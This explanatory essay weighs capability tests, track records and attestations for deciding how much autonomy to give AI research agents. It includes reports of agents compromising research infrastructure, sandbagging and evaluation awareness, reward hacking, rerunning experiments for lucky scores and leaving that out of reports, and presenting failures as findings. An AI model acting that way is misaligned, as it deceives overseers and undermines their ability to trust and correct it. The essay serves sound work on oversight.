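# Should AI research agents earn trust through track records rather than capability tests?

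## Research agents and the evidence for trusting them

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as planning a study, running experiments, analysing data and writing up results, with limited human direction. Its autonomy is the range of actions it may take without a person approving or checking them. Whoever sets that range can use evidence from tests the agent took beforehand, the graded history of its earlier work, or a third party's examination of it.

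In a hypothetical laboratory that trains small language models, an agent has proposed experiments for three months, and a researcher has read each proposal before the experiment ran and each result before the rest of the group saw it. The agent now produces more than the researcher can comfortably read, so the head of the laboratory must decide whether to let it run experiments and report results without review. Continued review would take up most of a skilled person's working day, but without it the agent could waste computing time or, worse, report a wrong result that nobody catches and that colleagues build on for a month.

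### The parts of an agent

A research agent is built around a model, the trained neural network that produces text and code. Software called the scaffold gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The tools let the model act, for example by browsing the web, executing code or adding jobs to the queue for the laboratory's computers. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. A change to any of these can change what the agent does. For example, a model can fill the job queue with useless experiments only if it has access to the queue.

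Public research software varies in how it checks whether work is good enough. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) catalogued 139 software repositories and noted the acceptance check in each. The check is done by a fixed program in 48 of them, by a language model in 33, and by both in 19. The other 39 have no acceptance check. This is less serious than it looks, because the catalogue includes code libraries, benchmarks and reading lists, and the coding scheme had no category for human review. Still, operators cannot assume that the research software they download includes a check.

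### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role that remains for the user. Applied to the laboratory, their five levels look like this:

| Level | User's role | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The researcher plans and runs the study; the agent suggests code or summarises a paper on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both carry out tasks; the researcher can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
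| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the study, and asks the researcher for feedback and direction on the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the study, and the researcher signs off on particular steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does the study, and the researcher watches |

(The level 1 "operator" is a person at the controls, but everywhere else below, the word means the party that runs the agent and is responsible for it.) The laboratory's present arrangement is close to level 4, and the head is considering level 5. Some of the steps between levels are bigger than the names suggest. At level 2 the researcher can take over the work and finish it by hand, while at level 3 the researcher may only be able to pause the agent, comment, or ask it to redo a step, without being able to freely edit what it produces.

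Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They imagine one agent, with the same model, tools and computer throughout, and give it the same request at each level of autonomy, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1 the user does the searching while the agent suggests search terms. At level 3 the agent drafts a plan for a literature review, and the user has it remove the data analysis because they want the research questions first. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult someone before every action, and they can let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-scoped job. So a laboratory does not have to grant autonomy to an agent with a high test score or a spotless record.

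The paper also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. The head of the laboratory can therefore limit an agent's agency as well as its autonomy. For example, the agent could launch experiments without review, but only on one machine and with a spending cap.

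The paper's definition of autonomy does not fit the laboratory's problem in one respect, because the head of the laboratory wants to know whether a person looks at the agent's work. The definition's "user" can be another AI agent, so an agent that consults a second agent before each step counts as having low autonomy even if no person ever looks.

### Three kinds of evidence about one agent

Suppose the head now gathers everything known about this agent. (The laboratory's numbers are invented.)

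A capability test is a set of tasks given to an agent before deployment to find out what it can do. The laboratory wrote 50 problems with known answers, and the agent solved 44. Public tests often report a more complex measure than a percentage. The evaluation organisation METR, for instance, publishes a "time horizon", the task length, measured in human expert time, at which it predicts an agent will succeed with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50% and 80% success, calculated from more than a hundred software tasks.

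A track record is the graded history of an agent's work on real tasks. Over three months, a researcher graded 300 pieces of work and found a serious error in 15.

An attestation is a signed statement by a third party that an agent or its developer meets a stated condition. Here an auditor has signed a statement that the developer logs every action the agent takes and employs people to follow up alerts. Feng and colleagues propose a similar "autonomy certificate", which an outside body would issue to a developer to tell others how an agent behaves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a real document with a similar structure. It concerns the speed of research at one company, not the reliability of one agent, but its readers must also accept an outsider's conclusion about evidence they cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public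 information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it did so.

The head needs to know whether the agent can do the work, how often it fails, and how it will behave when nobody checks. The evidence is good on the first question, decent on the second and poor on the third.

The test result, 44 out of 50, is evidence about whether the agent can do the work only if the work resembles the 50 problems. That condition matters because models that write research software very well can apparently still fall far short on a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents had to discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the paper's performance gain,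 after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Tests are also getting harder to build as models improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

An agent's track record is a better source for failure rates than a capability test. Reliability is the probability that an agent completes a task of a given kind without a serious error, so serious errors in 15 of 300 tasks suggest a reliability of about 95%. A test also gives a rate, but on problems chosen for their clear answers, while the record comes from the laboratory's own work, with its badly labelled data and vague requests. But the record includes only the errors the researcher noticed, on tasks the researcher chose to hand over.

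The agent's record of 300 tasks doesn't settle how it will behave unchecked, because it knew, or could infer, that someone would read the results. The test has a similar defect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which leading models deliberately underperformed on evaluations, or detected that they were being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The auditor's statement about logs and alerts helps the head judge whether someone would notice misconduct, but not how likely misconduct is.

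OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July. It also reports that on July 20 the company temporarily shut down the service it used to run training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Someone who had read only the success rates would have had no warning of the compromise.

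### Reputation and trust

Reputation and trust are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. An agent's reputation is the publicly available history of its performance. A reputation system is a set of rules for collecting reports on past behaviour and turning them into a score or profile that others can use. Trust is a delegator's private threshold for how good the evidence must be before handing over a particular task.

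The same reputation can justify skipping a review for one task and requiring it for another, as a rough calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability of a serious error, *L* the hours lost if the error goes unnoticed, and *R* the hours a review takes. If a review catches every error, skipping it makes sense when *p* × *L* is smaller than *R*. Suppose a review takes one hour. For a small experiment in which an error would waste five hours, the laboratory can skip the review as long as the agent fails less than 20% of the time. For a result that would set the direction of a 500-hour project, the limit is 0.2%. An agent with a 5% failure rate is well below the first limit but exceeds the second by a factor of 25. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, a review saves half as much time, so the limits double to 40% and 0.4%, and the agent still exceeds the stricter one.

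Tomašev and colleagues list several properties of a task that change the threshold. One is verifiability, or how easily someone can check the outcome. A program can check a formal mathematical proof, so the reputation of the agent that produced it hardly matters. Open-ended research is their contrasting example, since the delegator needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. Another property is reversibility. Someone can discard a draft email but may not be able to recover a deleted database. The laboratory's two requests differ in these respects. A wasteful experiment costs money, but someone can stop it, while a false result is harder to retract once colleagues have begun to rely on it. The head could reasonably let the agent launch experiments and still refuse to let it send out reports that no one has read.

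They also use "trust calibration" to mean matching trust to what an agent can do. The laboratory can miscalibrate by trusting a poor agent too much, or by continuing to read every line from a good one out of habit or after a single memorable mistake.

### What a reputation is for

A reputation can help people pick the better agent or set the right level of review. It can also give the rated party a reason to behave well. For example, a seller on an auction site who expects to sell there next year ships the goods, because a bad rating now means fewer buyers later.

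A track record can inform decisions and create incentives, but only the first use carries over easily to AI research agents. If past performance predicts future performance, the head of the laboratory can use the record whether or not the agent has any stake in it. Incentives require someone who stands to lose from a bad record. The developer does, since customers may leave, and so does an operator who sells the agent's services. Both have reason to fix faults and monitor well, but also to cheat. For example, they could whitewash, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one, or mount a Sybil attack, which means using many false identities to distort a reputation system.

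It is much less clear that the model itself has anything to lose. A seller remembers a bad rating and fears the next one, but a model may not remember last week's task, and a low score changes its behaviour only if someone puts the score into its instructions or trains on it. Training on the score can lead to what Tomašev and colleagues call reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in the measure and scores well in ways that defeat its designers' intent. An agent trained to please the laboratory's reviewer might learn to do sound research, or it might learn to write reports in which the reviewer finds no errors. The auction-site argument therefore does not fully apply to agents, and it would be a mistake to assume that a rated agent behaves well because it is rated.

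### How much research agents do in late 2026

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

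OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported how often agents complete tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October they completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

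OpenAI's November figure of 25% for the inference coding tasks counts only successes without human intervention, so the other 75% can include jobs that came out fine after a person stepped in. Udinmwen's TechRadar article on the November figures (2026) appeared under a description that misread this as agents failing 75% of the tasks. Interventions were common in the September figures, where more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one.

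OpenAI's numbers amount to a track record pooled across the whole company, and they have the usual faults of track records. An AI classifier graded the tasks for the September report, which left out those with uncertain outcomes. For the November comparison, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If researchers had learned to assign tasks that agents do well, the success rate would have risen even if the agents hadn't improved.

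Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says humans remain involved even where agents have taken over some components. This is compatible with OpenAI's rising success rates, which count single tasks, because the whole process can stay slow at some steps while others speed up. OpenAI itself wrote in September that the overall pace of progress would probably lag behind its measures. People also remain involved in the work at OpenAI.

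### Replace tests, add to them, or rely on neither

The laboratory could replace tests with track records. Good tests are becoming harder to make, while every working day adds graded tasks of the kind the laboratory cares about. A detailed record can also show a spread like OpenAI's, from 79% to 25% depending on the job, which a single test score would hide. But a new agent has no record, so someone must decide without one what it may do on its first day. For rare tasks, the lack of a record lasts for years.

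The more cautious proposal is to use track records alongside tests. A test would decide whether an agent gets any work, and its record would then decide how closely people check it, under rules for raising and lowering its autonomy. The test gives people a way to judge a new agent that has no record. The combination is less useful for predicting how an agent behaves when nobody checks its work. A test that the agent can recognise and a record built up under review may both mislead in the same direction, which would make them weaker evidence than two independent sources.

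Another view is that when stakes are high enough, a person must approve the step whatever the agent's track record or test results. Feng and colleagues consider level 1, in which the user stays in charge throughout, well suited to high-stakes work that requires expertise. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on authority where an action cannot be undone. The obvious objection is that, with agents doing three workdays of work for each human workday, a person who has to approve everything will soon approve things without reading them, so the rule can only work if it covers few steps. The head of the laboratory would have to choose those steps in advance, relying partly on the agent's own proposals, from which the laboratory first learns what an experiment involves. The subtitle of Owen and Bye's article on automated research, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests a reason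 for caution about those proposals.

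## What a capability test shows

The laboratory's agent solved 44 of 50 test problems before it did any real work. For a new agent, a score like that may be the only evidence. Whoever ran the test had to choose the problems, give the agent tools and a budget, grade the answers and decide how many correct ones were enough. Slightly different choices could have raised or lowered the same agent's score by several points.

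### Where a score comes from

The laboratory picked problems with known answers because it could grade them easily. Such problems tend to be well specified, and agents do better on well-specified work, so the score probably overstates how well the agent would handle vague requests. Broken tasks lower the score, because even a good agent fails when a data file is missing or the answer key is wrong. Even benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare their models, can have defects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks made by others. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on the other four.

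The score also depends on the agent's tools and budget. A buggy scaffold, a low spending cap or a setting that limits how long the model reasons will make the score too low. It will be too high if the testers use a better scaffold than the laboratory's own, or help the agent when it gets stuck. Because the score reflects the scaffold as well as the model, it may be hard to reproduce later. When METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold (METR, 2026).

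Grading can also err in both directions. A program that compares answers is cheap and consistent, but it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format or accept a bad method that happens to give the right number. An expert who reads the work can catch both errors but costs much more.

Suppose someone sets the pass mark at 45 out of 50. An agent that would solve 85% of such problems in the long run has about a 22% chance of passing, and one that would solve 95% has about a 4% chance of failing. These figures assume that success on one problem doesn't affect the next. If a developer submits five versions of the 85% agent, there is about a 71% chance that at least one passes.

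A mark of 90% is too low for a result that would steer a 500-hour project, for which the laboratory earlier calculated a maximum failure rate of 0.2%. Even a perfect score on 50 problems could not establish a rate that low, because an agent with a 2% failure rate, ten times the limit, would get all 50 right about 36% of the time.

### METR's time horizon

A percentage score depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. METR's time horizon is meant to avoid this problem by measuring difficulty in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two existing collections and on 66 new, shorter ones, and compared those times with how often models succeeded at the same tasks.

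The standard analysis assumes that success falls smoothly as the logarithm of human time rises. One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. Take an invented agent with *h* = 24 hours and *β* = 1. Its 80% horizon is 6 hours. At 99% it is about 15 minutes, and at the 99.8% that the laboratory wants for its most important results, about 3 minutes. Nobody should take those last two figures literally, since they depend on a handful of failures on very short tasks, some of which may be grading errors. But a headline figure of "24 hours" is plainly no licence to leave an agent alone for a day. The hours aren't the agent's own running time either.

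In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

The results were worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to what a head of research does, and they need a human grader whose own judgement is open to dispute.

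Even on checkable tasks, measurement has become harder because models now fail few of them, and a curve needs failures to fix its position. By March 2026 models had nearly exhausted METR's older task set, and its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set had few very long tasks, and that the human times for those were more often guesses than measurements. Measuring those times properly takes a lot of specialist work. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

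Errors in the human times cause errors in the horizons, and even their direction is uncertain. METR (2026) thinks that noise in these times inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. One correction would lower them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. METR also averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individuals would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

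The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the smooth-curve assumption. Tasks hardly got harder for AI as the time humans needed rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

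The time horizon is therefore useful for tracking how fast the field is moving, but it is a poor basis for setting one agent's autonomy. To do that, the laboratory needs to know how long a task the agent can complete with high reliability in the laboratory's own kind of work, and the measure is weakest for this purpose.

### Testing research itself

Most tests avoid open-ended research because no program can grade it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests it with "shadow evaluations". An agent is given the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

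They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments, its own virtual machine and access to the open web.

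The authors scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in mainly for logistics. This surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the eleven had predicted a loop of errors that the agent could not resolve.

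The agents lacked a sense of when to keep going. Their opening hypotheses resembled the human authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. On the data question, the agent considered six approaches and abandoned them all within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this inference "a huge leap". Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. The agents also had AI reviewers, and their own reviewing subagent did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

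Two papers is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may partly explain why one wrote up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, repeating the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a scaffold from its developer, produced nearly all the same failures. The results are good evidence that agents of mid-2026 fell short on this kind of question, but much weaker evidence about routine, incremental research or about models released since.

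InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, uses a measured score instead of an expert grader. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a new post-training technique, a way of improving a model after its main training. The models had to match the gains from a human paper, which describes a method for a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt reached 15% of those gains.

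The 15% figure shows that even a measurable result depends heavily on how it is graded. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains. But it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that didn't come from the method itself. They think even this 15% came from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Someone grading strictly for innovation could reasonably give the method zero.

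Epoch also tested agents on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which covered 11 tasks and six models. Graders used a rubric listing what an employee's work would have to get right. The highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average.

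This result does not show that the models are two-thirds of the way to automation. A person at Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs, and the items that the models met may have been the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study. A grader with a rubric might give credit for the code, the analysis and the clear write-up even though the conclusion was wrong.

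In November the best models were newer, but again none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. The result against the employee standard slightly understates what the models can do, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It had already removed a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

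### Contamination, shortcuts and tests an agent can recognise

Contamination means that a model has seen the test, or its answers, in training. InnovationEval had this problem within months. Between building the task and publishing the results, Epoch gained access to newer models whose training data probably included the paper they were supposed to rediscover. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without mentioning where the idea came from. It had searched the code for the method's name. Still, no model matched the original result, including Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. Contamination raised scores, but the results also showed that models still had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

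Keeping tasks private helps prevent contamination, and about 85% of METR's older task set was private. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. The drop came from the model's high scores on one public set of research-engineering tasks. Contamination could explain those scores, but METR thought they seemed legitimate, and the model may just have been good at those tasks.

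A benchmark shortcut is a way of satisfying the grader without doing the task. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed in 2026 that an agent could score 100% on benchmarks without solving their tasks. This proves that the graders were weak, but not that ordinary models exploit them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has better evidence on that question. Its staff reviewed transcripts, the step-by-step logs of test runs, and found cases in which models had passed by cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also describes many cases of cheating by GPT-5, which METR detected by having an AI system review the model's reasoning.

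In InnovationEval's transcripts, Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training runs so that luck alone would eventually produce a better score. Both models recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 even wrote there that it was repeating runs only in the hope of a luckier version of the trained model. Its final report gave the repeats a brief mention, while Sol's left them out. Most of what the write-ups contained was true, but someone who read only them would have been misled.

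In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no significant cheating of this sort. The agents repeatedly withdrew attractive claims that the evidence didn't support. Subagents misstated results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Perhaps agents cheat more when there is a single number to raise, which InnovationEval had and the shadow evaluations did not. But the models and instructions also differed, so the comparison can't show whether that was the cause.

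Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because a better grader doesn't remove it. An agent that can tell it is being tested might deliberately do badly, for example to avoid restrictions on very capable systems, or it might behave more carefully than it would at work. The second possibility is worse for the laboratory's decision. Knowing about the test doesn't let an agent solve a problem beyond its ability, so an honest pass on a hard task is still evidence of ability. But an agent may behave well only when it expects someone to check.

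Testers can try to disguise the test, but Kirgis and colleagues consider this increasingly infeasible with capable models. They told their agent that they would grade it against a conference's review form, and accepted that this might change its behaviour. METR instead looked for signs of deliberate failure in GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. That method works only as long as models write down what they are doing. Fable 5 did so in October 2026, to its own disadvantage, but there is no guarantee that the next model will.

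### Do scores predict later work?

Medical researchers have tested whether an examination doctors take before practice predicts how their patients fare. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied roughly 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure, all under doctors who had trained at medical schools abroad. A score one standard deviation higher on the clinical knowledge part of the US licensing examination was associated with about 4% lower mortality. This difference is relative, so if 10 in 100 patients died under the lower-scoring doctors, about 9.6 in 100 would die under the higher-scoring ones.

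*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compares an examination with supervisors' ratings, which are closer to a track record, for about 6,900 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification examination were about 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Ratings by the doctors' training programmes, which had watched them work for years, showed no such association.

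This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace tests with records. Supervisors may rate nearly everyone as ready, which leaves little variation in the ratings to predict anything with. A record of checked outcomes might predict better than supervisors' impressions. But the laboratory's record also consists of one researcher's grades, so the same concern applies to it.

Neither study randomly assigned patients to doctors, so some of the difference could come from where the high scorers work. Both studies also include only people who qualified, and the gap between those who passed and those who failed badly is presumably larger. Applying the result to AI is a bigger problem. Examiners can assume that a person who answers difficult questions about heart failure has also picked up ordinary competence, such as noticing that a chart belongs to another patient. This assumption often fails for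 models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can write and run an experiment but still mistake its own settings for a discovery.

Direct evidence on AI agents is thin and mostly discouraging. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates implied by benchmarks are 33 times those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those from Google's.

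The exact ratios deserve little weight. Naam did not have METR measurements for all the models, and so converted their scores on Epoch's index into horizons. The companies' figures come from everyday use, where the jobs are messier, and OpenAI counts only unaided successes. Some of the gap therefore comes from differences in counting. The direction of the gap still fits Epoch's findings, and a laboratory that used a benchmark horizon to forecast results in its own work would probably expect too much.

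A low score on a capability test may be more useful than a high one. An agent that cannot solve well-defined problems with known answers, given decent tools and enough budget, is unlikely to manage messier ones. If it solves them all, it has shown one ability that research requires, and the laboratory still has to find out whether it has the others.

### What a test can do that a record cannot

The strongest argument for testing is that it can reveal failures before they do harm. A track record comes from real work, so each failure in it has already done some harm. In one of the shadow evaluations, the agent put an access token, which works like a password, into the project's code repository. Kirgis and colleagues found it when they reviewed the logs, and could treat it as a research finding. The same mistake in a company's public code could let a stranger into its systems. The laboratory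 would rather learn about this habit before it gives the agent real credentials.

Testers can also repeat a test, give two agents the same problem, or change only the scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues partly isolated the scaffold in this way, but they changed the model too. In daily work, agents get different tasks from different people, and nobody reruns a job to find out whether the agent was lucky.

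A track record is least informative about rare situations. Suppose one task in a thousand tempts the agent to hide a mistake, perhaps because a deadline is close and an earlier result turns out to be wrong. The laboratory's agent does about 100 tasks a month, so this happens about once every ten months, and collecting 50 cases would take more than forty years. A tester could write 50 versions in a few weeks and run them overnight. They could plant a corrupted dataset, leave a password in a shared folder, or have a senior colleague ask for a result that the data don't support. Some of these situations may do serious damage the first time they come up in ordinary work.

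Staging dangerous situations requires real containment, as the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test showed when an agent with internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project. Staging also raises the problem of evaluation awareness again, since a planted password can look planted. A pass is therefore less informative than a failure, because an agent that leaves the password alone may be trustworthy or may have recognised the set-up. If the agent uses the password, the laboratory learns something important whatever the agent believed about the situation.

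## How much a run of past successes proves

The laboratory's estimate of a 5% failure rate, from 15 serious errors in 300 tasks, is reasonable because the record is fairly long and contains more than a few errors. Dividing errors by tasks works much less well when the record is short or the agent has never failed.

### Counting successes and failures

Suppose one agent has finished 9 of 10 tasks without a serious error and another has finished 90 of 100. Both have succeeded 90% of the time, but luck could easily explain a record of only ten tasks.

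To put numbers on this, let *q* be an agent's reliability, and treat each task as a toss of the same biased coin. The probability of *s* successes and *f* failures is then proportional to *q*^*s* × (1 − *q*)^*f*. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of *q* was before anyone saw the record, and multiplies it by this probability. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *q*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *q*)^(*b*−1), because the product has the same form:

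*q*^(*a*+*s*−1) × (1 − *q*)^(*b*+*f*−1)

Updating on a record therefore only means adding the successes to *a* and the failures to *b*. The estimate of reliability is the average of the new distribution, (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*). Setting *a* and *b* to 1 gives a uniform prior, which makes every reliability from 0 to 1 equally plausible at the start, and the estimate becomes (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. With a uniform prior, it gives these results:

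| Record | Estimated reliability | 95% range | Chance that reliability is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 83% | 59% to 98% | 32% |
| 90 of 100 | 89% | 83% to 94% | 0.5% |
| 285 of 300 (the laboratory's agent) | 95% | 92% to 97% | practically zero |

If a job needs at least 80% reliability, an agent with 9 successes in 10 attempts has about a one in three chance of not being reliable enough. For an agent with 90 successes in 100 attempts, the chance is about one in 200.

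The prior can also include the capability test result. The agent solved 44 of 50 test problems. If the head decides to count each test problem as a tenth of a real task, the test adds 4.4 to *a* and 0.6 to *b*. The one-tenth weight is a guess, but it soon matters little. The estimate would come almost entirely from the test on the agent's first day, and by 300 tasks the test would change it by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

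### A record with no failures

An agent that fails with probability *p* on each task has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of getting through *n* tasks without a failure. To get an upper limit on *p*, find the failure rate at which such a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 200 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5%.

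The rule also gives the number of clean tasks needed to show that a failure rate is below a chosen limit. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the agent needs about 30,000 clean tasks, which would take the laboratory 25 years at 100 tasks a month. The laboratory calculated a limit of 0.2% for results that steer a 500-hour project, and showing a rate below that limit would take 1,500 clean tasks, or 15 months. If the agent makes one serious error in that time, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the agent needs roughly 2,400 tasks to meet the same limit.

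The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 1.5% would complete 200 tasks without a failure less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's failure rate is below 1.5%, because that chance also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the run. The two calculations give nearly the same number with a uniform prior, which assumes that all failure rates were equally likely beforehand.

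A clean record is less reassuring about a long run of future work. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next task succeeds after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), or 99.5% after 200. For the chance that the next *n* all succeed, multiply the chances for each task in turn:

(*n*+1)/(*n*+2) × (*n*+2)/(*n*+3) × … × 2*n*/(2*n*+1) = (*n*+1)/(2*n*+1)

The middle terms cancel, leaving a result just over one half for any *n*. If the head stops reviewing after 200 clean tasks, then on this evidence alone there is about an even chance of at least one serious error in the next 200.

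### Why operation alone can't prove very high reliability

Engineers ran into this problem when aircraft began to depend on complex software. A common requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a similar standard by running the software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate.

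Fixing faults as they appear doesn't get around this, because the bugs that survive long testing are the ones that rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

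In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same even odds as above, in hours instead of tasks. After 1,000 hours without a failure, and with no useful prior beliefs, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000. In their example, an observer who concludes from those 1,000 hours that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began. The test raised the observer's estimate by only about four percentage points, and the rest came from faith in the developers.

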